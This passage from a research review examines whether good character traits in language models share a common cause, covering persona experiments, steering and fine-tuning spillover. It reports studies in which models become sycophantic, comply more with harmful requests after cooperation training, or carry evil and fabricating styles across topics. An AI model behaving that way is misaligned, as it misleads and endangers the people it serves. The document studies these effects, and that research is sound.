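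These associations differ between models. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 826 simulated answer sheets from a short questionnaire on extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism (a trait linked to aggression and antisocial behaviour). Each model turned every sheet into a character, then answered the same questionnaire and a Big Five questionnaire as that character. Extraversion on the first questionnaire correlated with agreeableness on the second at 0.86 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.29 for GPT-3.5. Its correlation with conscientiousness ranged from −0.68 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to +0.12 for Llama 3.2 3B. Since all the models started from the same sheets, these differences must come from how each model built and played its characters.

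### Softened extremes and spillover

Changing only one trait in the persona shows more directly what a model infers. Amidei and colleagues altered the answer sheets to give the maximum psychoticism score of 6. The table shows the resulting characters' average psychoticism score and how far each trait moved compared with characters from the original sheets.

| Model | Psychoticism reached | Change in psychoticism | Change in extraversion | Change in neuroticism |
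|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.51 | +4.90 | +0.03 | −0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 4.75 | +3.88 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.50 | +3.75 | +0.32 | −0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.12 | +2.16 | +1.19 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.75 | +1.37 | +0.51 | +0.30 |

Every model averaged below 6, the maximum and the correct score for the extreme persona. Mistakes can only lower a score that should be 6, so they might explain much of Claude's shortfall, but they are unlikely to explain averages near 3. Amidei and colleagues suggest that safety training, architecture and training data may have influenced the results. If post-training makes unpleasant characters harder to play, persona samples will lack part of the range researchers hoped to restore.

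The two models that ended up furthest from the target also had the largest spillover onto extraversion. GPT-3.5 raised extraversion by more than half a point for every point of psychoticism. In GPT-4o, the other two traits barely moved. If psychoticism and extraversion correlated across ordinary personas, we could not tell from the correlation whether it came from the answer sheets or from this kind of spillover.

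### Assigning traits independently

A factorial design separates the two sources for several traits at once. The researcher assigns a high or low level of each trait to every persona and uses all combinations equally often, so that the assigned traits are uncorrelated. The next step is to regress each measured trait on all the assigned traits:

measured(j) = average(j) + B(j, 1) × assigned(1) + B(j, 2) × assigned(2) + … + remainder

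An assigned trait has the value +1 for high and −1 for low. The diagonal effects, such as B(1, 1), measure how well the model follows the instruction for a trait. The off-diagonal effects, such as B(2, 1), measure how much assigning one trait changes another.

Suppose a researcher writes 100 personas, 25 for each combination of honesty and caution, and obtains these averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

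| Assigned honesty | Assigned caution | Measured honesty | Measured caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| High | Low | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Low | High | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Low | Low | 1.9 | 1.8 |

In a balanced design, the effect of an assigned trait is half the difference between the average scores when that trait is high and when it is low. Measured caution averages 3.4 when assigned honesty is high and 2.6 when it is low, so the effect of assigned honesty on measured caution is 0.4.

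| | Assigned honesty | Assigned caution |
|---|---|---|
| Measured honesty | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Measured caution | 0.4 | 0.8 |

This model makes honest characters more cautious but hardly makes cautious characters more honest. Without noise, the covariance between the measured traits is 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.48 and their variances are 1.01 and 0.80, so they correlate at 0.53. Since the assigned traits are uncorrelated, this correlation comes entirely from spillover. The next table compares this case with one where the researcher instead writes texts in which the two traits correlate at 0.8.

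| | Independent texts | Texts correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 0 | 0.80 |
| Spillover as above | 0.53 | 0.93 |

An ordinary persona study reports only the final correlation, so a value of 0.8 could come entirely from the texts.

If the model reduced every character to a single good–bad dimension, assigned honesty and assigned caution would move the two measured traits in the same proportion, and 1.0 / 0.4 would equal 0.1 / 0.8. The ratios are 2.5 and 0.125, so the model keeps the two traits largely separate despite a correlation of 0.53.

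With 100 personas and a remaining SD of 0.6 between personas of the same type, each effect has a standard error of 0.06. The effect of 0.4 is clear, but with an estimate of 0.1 the true effect could easily be zero. Asking the same personas again reduces noise but isn't a substitute for adding new ones. The researcher also needs many different texts for each combination. If every honest character happens to be an accountant, the measured effect of honesty includes whatever the model associates with accountants.

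A persona's wording can also mix traits. "Responsible" might suggest both honesty and caution, so independent raters should check that a text for one trait doesn't describe another. The model may also soften extreme personas, in which case a small spillover may only mean that the assigned trait hardly changed. Comparing each off-diagonal effect with the diagonal effect in the same column helps detect this, provided that both measured traits have similar scales and neither is near a ceiling.

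A model may also portray a character inaccurately when the assigned traits rarely go together, such as being very honest but reckless. Amidei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models deviated from expected answers for such personas. Adding the product of two assigned traits to the regression would detect this. With ten traits at two levels each, a full design needs 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 can keep the traits uncorrelated, but the regression then can't separate the effects of single traits from those of particular combinations.

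Serapio-García and colleagues prompted models with all 32 combinations of high and low Big Five traits, each paired with 50 biographies, for 1,600 respondents per model. To judge success, they compared scores on each trait when it was prompted high and when it was prompted low (the diagonal effects). They released their test scores, so other researchers could estimate how prompting one trait affects scores on the others (the off-diagonal effects). In a separate experiment that changed one trait at a time, the untargeted traits stayed relatively stable, although conscientiousness and neuroticism moved somewhat.

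### Why spillover says little about the default assistant

If a well-run factorial study found that honest characters are always cautious, it would show that describing a character as honest changes how cautiously the model plays it, but not that the assistant's own honesty and caution, without a persona prompt, come from one disposition. A novelist who is honest but reckless could still write every honest character as cautious.

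Persona prompts also create variation from a different source than the variation that post-training removed. Base models may have differed in honesty because of their training data, while personas differ because of their prompts, so the correlations between traits across personas needn't match those across base models.

The opposite result wouldn't settle the question either. A model that follows instructions well can play an honest but reckless character when asked, just as GPT-4o raised psychoticism with almost no effect on extraversion. The model's default honesty and caution could still share a cause that explicit instructions override.

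Spillover is more informative if the default assistant is itself a character the model has learned to play. Training the assistant to be more honest might then also make it more cautious, because the model associates the two traits in characters generally. A factorial persona study could predict which traits should move together and in which direction. Testing the prediction would require changing one trait in the assistant and measuring the others without a persona prompt.

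## Experiments that can tell a common cause from an artifact

The most direct test of a common cause is to change one trait in an assistant and measure the others. Researchers can also change the items, the respondents or the scoring method, since each explanation for a correlation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | Harder items | Different respondents | Different scoring method | One trait changed on purpose |
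|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Correlation stays, or rises if scores were near the ceiling | Stays while the cause still varies | Stays | Other traits move, if the change acts on the cause |
| Some developers do more separate training on every trait | Stays | Weakens among models that had equal effort | Stays | Other traits don't move |
| Restricted range | Little change | Changes when the range widens | Little change | No prediction |
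| Ceiling | Usually rises if the traits are related | Changes when weaker models join | Little change, unless the method separates top scores | Declines show, improvements don't |
| Response bias | Stays | Depends on how much the bias varies | Falls with balanced items or behavioural tests | Self-reports may move together without the behaviour |
| Judge's halo effect | Stays | Depends on how much the judge's impressions vary | Falls when each trait has its own judge | Other scores may move, but only with that judge |

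A correlation often has several of these sources at once, so an experiment will more often weaken it than remove it. Changing a trait on purpose can distinguish a common cause from well-funded developers training each trait separately. New items or a new judge can't, because the correlation should survive in both cases.

### The same models before and after post-training

To find out what post-training contributes, researchers would ideally give the same items to many base models and to two later checkpoints of each, one saved after instruction tuning and one after preference tuning. The prompt format and the judge should stay the same. Researchers should compare covariances as well as correlations and the regression slopes that Han and colleagues reported. The scores need to stay in their original units, because standardising them at each stage would erase the changes in spread.

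The study should also test whether the traits have the same loadings at each stage of training. A test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in different groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes a weaker version, metric invariance, in which the loadings are equal but average scores and noise may differ. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), the loadings from models' answers differed substantially from those in human data. The study can make the same comparison between stages of training.

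With one general factor, the covariance of two traits is the product of their loadings and the factor's variance. If post-training leaves the loadings unchanged, it must therefore multiply every covariance by the same number. The table shows three possible results for honesty, caution and humility, whose loadings in the base models are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Covariance | Base models | General variance halves | General variance grows by half | Humility's loading halves |
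|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and caution | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Honesty and humility | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Caution and humility | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A ceiling can produce the same result as in the last column. If scores are normally distributed, a ceiling on one trait multiplies its covariances with the other traits by the share of models below the ceiling. When half the models reach the maximum for humility, humility's covariances halve even though its causes have not changed.

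Post-training can also create shared variance without raising the covariance, if it removes old differences between models as it adds new ones. Suppose the covariance between honesty and caution is 0.30 in the base models. Post-training halves every difference between those models, which lowers the covariance to 0.075, and adds new differences with a covariance of 0.20. The total is 0.275, slightly less than before, but most of it is new. To detect this, researchers can predict each tuned model's scores from its base model's scores on all the traits, then calculate the covariance of the prediction errors. Post-training has created shared variance if this covariance is clearly positive for many pairs of traits, appears with more than one scoring method and doesn't come from just a few developers' models. Running the same analysis on intermediate checkpoints would show at which stage the shared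 variance arose.

This test needs reliable scores from the base models. If those scores are noisy, the prediction misses some differences that existed before post-training, and they then look new. A questionnaire that base models can't follow, as in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, causes a bigger problem, because covariances between traits could rise simply because the post-trained models can follow it. Two measures of each trait should agree in the base models before anyone interprets a change.

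Having too few models is another obstacle. With 24 models and trait variances of 1, a covariance of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.22, so a study would probably miss a rise to 0.45. With 200 models, the standard error is still 0.07. Few developers publish every stage, but a researcher could train many copies of one small base model on different mixtures of post-training data. The results would then depend on which mixtures the researcher chose.

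### Items that bring scores off the ceiling

Harder scenarios could show whether a ceiling caused corrigibility's low loading on Petrova and Burden's general factor. If the new scores were well spread and reliable but corrigibility still had a low loading, it would be distinct from the other behaviours.

Harder items can introduce a common cause of their own. If a scenario is hard because the model has to follow a long technical argument, capability will affect the score. It's better to make good behaviour require a greater sacrifice while keeping the situation easy to understand. For example, the model might have to accept a correction that undoes hours of its work. Researchers should also choose the items using models outside the main study. If they keep the items that the study's own models failed, they will select partly for chance failures, including those caused by the judge's errors.

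### Choosing between equally desirable statements

A forced-choice questionnaire, in which the respondent compares two statements instead of rating each one, can also make it harder for models to describe themselves favourably. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built 30 pairs of statements that concern different Big Five traits but are almost equally desirable, differing by at most 0.18 points on a 9-point scale. For example, they paired "Get chores done right away" with "Make friends easily", both rated 8.07 for desirability. Two language models supplied the ratings. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

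Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. Each persona rated 60 statements one at a time and also compared them in pairs (forced choice), both on seven-point scales. Each did so once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress shifted single-statement ratings significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait, but only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant with forced choice.

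Okada and colleagues measure each shift relative to how much it varies between personas, so a noisier questionnaire would produce smaller effects. Forced choice collected 30 answers instead of 60, but halving the number would by itself lower the effects by a factor of at most about 1.4, which is too little to explain the drop. The personas' intended profiles also remained recognisable, since the estimated scores usually still correlated with them at 0.5 or more, although ordinary ratings gave stronger correlations.

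However, this format is a poor test for a general factor of good character. The scoring model treats each answer as depending on the difference between two traits, weighted by how sensitive each statement is to its trait. In all 30 pairs, both statements describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end. If one persona is better than another by the same amount on every trait, the differences largely cancel out and the two personas give similar answers. The format therefore removes most of a real general factor along with the bias. It is more useful for finding which traits remain related once overall desirability is removed. The scoring model also assumes that the five traits are uncorrelated, so a study of trait correlations would have to estimate the correlations instead.

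Simple scoring makes matters worse. If a researcher ranks the statements in each block and adds up the ranks for each trait, every respondent has the same total, and a high score on one trait forces lower scores elsewhere. Since the total doesn't vary, the variances and covariances of the k traits must sum to zero. If all traits have equal variance, their average correlation is therefore

average r = −1 / (k − 1)

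With five traits, this is −0.25 no matter what the respondents are like. Okada and colleagues avoid the constant total by estimating the underlying traits from the pattern of comparisons.

### Self-reports, judges and people

Measuring each trait with two methods helps separate a general factor from a shared measurement bias. The table compares two invented cases in which every score has a variance of 1. In the first, the general factor contributes 0.3 of that variance and each method's bias contributes 0.2. In the second, there is no general factor and the bias contributes 0.5. In both cases, the trait-specific part contributes 0.3 and noise contributes 0.2.

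| Correlation between scores for | General part and some bias | Bias only |
|---|---|---|
| The same trait, different methods | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.3 | 0 |

A study with one method would find a correlation of 0.5 whether it came from a common cause or an artifact. Correlating honesty measured by one method with caution measured by another distinguishes the two, but only if the methods have unrelated biases.

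Contreras gives a reason to doubt this for self-reports and language-model judges. Three language models judged 2,500 responses to ordinary requests from the 25 models in that study, and 151 people rated 300 of those responses. No language model judged responses from its own company's models. The next table shows the correlations across models for responsiveness, a broad factor that resembles being a good assistant.

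| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-report and judges | 0.53 |
| Judges and people | 0.59 |
| Self-report and people | 0.18 |

The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but this was a single test without a correction for multiple comparisons. Response length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the difference. With these held constant, self-reports correlated at 0.67 with the judges and 0.30 with people.

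One underlying quality could still explain all three correlations. If it did so alone, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings would be at least the product of the other two, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed 0.18 is lower, but the 95% interval for the gap includes zero, so a bias that judges share with self-reports is possible but unproven. Until researchers settle this, human ratings are a safer second method than ratings from another language model.

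Contreras gave models both agree–disagree items and short scenarios about the same tendencies, in which the models chose what they would do. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A general factor found with one format might therefore not appear with the other.

### Changing one trait and measuring the rest

If a researcher trains a model only on examples of honesty and its caution also rises, the developer's separate spending on caution data can't explain the change. Such spillover is therefore stronger evidence of a common cause than a correlation across models. The size of the spillover depends on what the training changes. Suppose honesty and caution load equally on a general factor and correlate at 0.5 across models. Training that acts only on the general factor would move both traits equally, while training that acts only on the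 part specific to honesty wouldn't move caution at all. If training changed honesty in the same way that models naturally differ in it, caution should move about half as far. A lack of spillover doesn't rule out a common cause, since the training might not have acted on it.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested this with 24 traits and three models. They increased one trait at a time using a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. They then measured all the other traits, after removing test questions that also bore on unintended traits. In the typical successful run, the other traits moved 27% as far as the target. This figure ignores the direction of the changes, so noise can only increase it, and they did each run only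 once.

A single general factor should produce a similar pattern of spillover whichever way researchers change a trait. The fine-tuning results only partly match this prediction.

| Predictor of the spillover from fine-tuning | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
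| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The effect in the opposite direction, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

Some of the spillover also contradicts the idea of a single good character. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests and punitiveness in all three models, and fine-tuning for virtue ethics raised spitefulness. Three clusters of traits accounted for about half of the variance in spillover, so the spillover had shared structure, but not along a single scale from bad to good.

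Training can also shift many traits regardless of which one it targets. Hunter, Terry and colleagues call this drift and found that it moved one model, Qwen3.5-9B, back towards its base version. An experiment on one trait therefore needs control runs that train on unrelated traits. For example, if honesty training raises caution by 0.5 but training on unrelated traits raises it by 0.4 on average, only 0.1 is specific to honesty. Drift may also explain some of the agreement between models in the table.

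### Evidence for shared structure inside models

Steering changes a model's behaviour without training it. Researchers compare the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, then add the average difference to the activations while the model writes. If adding one such difference changes several behaviours, those behaviours share at least part of a mechanism.

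In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded activations while three models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. In each model, the first principal component separated roles that resemble the usual assistant from fantastical ones. This component correlated above 0.92 between models. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to claim another identity and sometimes made them write in a mystical style. Steering towards it reduced harmful answers to prompts telling the model to play a harmful character. When Lu and colleagues instead only prevented activations from falling below a typical level on this axis, harmful answers fell by nearly 60% with no loss on four capability tests.

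This is good evidence that a common cause affects several behaviours, but that cause is probably closer to staying in the assistant role than to good character. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant role, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers. Explaining 70% of the variance between roles also took between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model. Differences between roles in one model need not resemble differences between assistants from several companies.

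The axis may exist before post-training. In Gemma 2 27B, the base model's components were nearly identical to the instruct model's. However, the base model was processing answers that the instruct model had written, so some of the similarity may come from the text. Separate experiments that steered two base models along the axis give better evidence. Under steering, both models described themselves more often as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants.

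Other evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two models on answers written in an evil, sycophantic or fabricating style. Models trained on health questions showed the same style when answering questions about careers or car maintenance. Training on evil answers produced far more misalignment than training on answers that were merely wrong.

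These results show that a trait carries over between topics, but not that one trait changes another. In a version where models learned to show the character only in some conversations, the target trait rose sharply while the other two stayed low. Su and colleagues also note that their measurements of internal activations are correlational. Earlier steering experiments, summarised in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), give better evidence of causation because adding a persona direction induced misalignment and subtracting it suppressed misalignment.

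### Separate forms of sycophancy

Behaviours that share a name can have different mechanisms. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user. They steered one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on all three. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged across the models' layers.

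| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreeing with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B | Agreeing with true claims | 8.7 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreeing with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreeing with true claims | 7.6 | 2.2 | 29% |
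| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 20% |

The evidence that praise is separate from false agreement is fairly strong, especially in Qwen3-30B. Both were rare before steering, so each had room to rise, but steering one upwards hardly raised the other.

Ceiling and floor effects weaken the evidence about the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the models agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering false agreement upwards therefore couldn't raise true agreement, and steering true agreement downwards could barely lower false agreement. As a result, the experiment would have missed a mechanism that moves both in the same direction.

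A harder test left more room for change in either direction, since Qwen3-30B initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered false agreement on this test, the intended effect was 4.5 times the largest side effect, compared with 2.9 times when they steered true agreement. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the model's early layers and separated later. The two behaviours seem to share an early signal of agreement but have partly separate mechanisms after that.

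Steering one personality trait can also modestly shift another. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more nervous made it more careless, with a side effect 18% as large as the intended one. The steering evidence fits partial overlap between traits better than complete independence or a single disposition.

### When a ceiling hides spillover

If caution already averages 4.9 out of 5, honesty training can raise it by at most 0.1, however strongly the two traits are connected. Training the model to be less honest would leave caution room to fall, but it may generalise differently from training the model to be more honest. Harder items, on which caution scores can rise or fall, are therefore better.

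A mathematical transformation can't replace those items. Hunter, Terry and colleagues convert scores from 0 to 100 to a logarithmic scale that stretches both ends. On this scale, the step from 99 to 100 is about 28 times as large as the step from 50 to 51. This magnifies small differences near the top, but it also magnifies small errors by the judge, and two models that both score 100 remain tied.

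A ceiling on the target trait, by contrast, raises the spillover ratio. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning raised the expression of unwanted traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. Stronger training could hardly raise those scores further, but other traits could keep changing. Studies should therefore measure spillover at several strengths and compare interventions that change the target trait by the same amount, rather than those with the same steering strength, because the effect of a given strength can differ between stages. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used separately tuned strengths for post-trained models.

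### A simulation with a known answer

Researchers can test these analyses on simulated data whose causes they chose before applying them to real models. The simulation should have as many models and developers as the real study. Each simulated model gets a general part, specific parts and noise, which determine its probabilities for the answers 1 to 5. Researchers then simulate post-training with the reward formula from the earlier examples, which produces realistic ceilings and losses of spread. Next, they sample answers, add any response bias or halo effect, and run the whole analysis, including the rules for dropping items and choosing corrections.

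The simulated cases should include some that an ordinary analysis cannot tell apart. The next table describes three sets of ten traits before any ceiling is applied.

| Simulated cause | Average correlation | First component's share | Is there a common cause of the traits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General part 0.5, specific parts 0.3, noise 0.2 | 0.5 | 55% | Yes |
| Response bias 0.5, specific parts 0.3, noise 0.2 | 0.5 | 55% | No |
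| Two developers 2 standard deviations apart on every trait, which they train separately | 0.5 | 55% | No |

Analyzing only the first component leads to the same conclusion in all three cases. Adding a second scoring method should identify the response bias, and a simulated intervention on one trait should identify the separate training. If the full analysis still can't tell the cases apart with the planned number of models, the real study won't be able to either.

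Repeating the simulation many times also shows how often the analysis gives a false positive. With 24 independent models, a correlation above 0.40 or below −0.40 is significant at the 5% level. If the models carry only as much information as 10 independent ones, as in Petrova and Burden's sample, unrelated traits will pass that threshold about a quarter of the time.

A simulation contains only the artifacts the researcher thought of, so a further check should use real models. The researcher could choose two harmless habits, such as British spelling and ending answers with a question, and first confirm that training one doesn't affect the other. They could then fine-tune many copies of a small model, training some heavily on both habits and others very little. The two habits will correlate strongly across the copies, but a sound analysis should still conclude that changing one wouldn't change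 the other.
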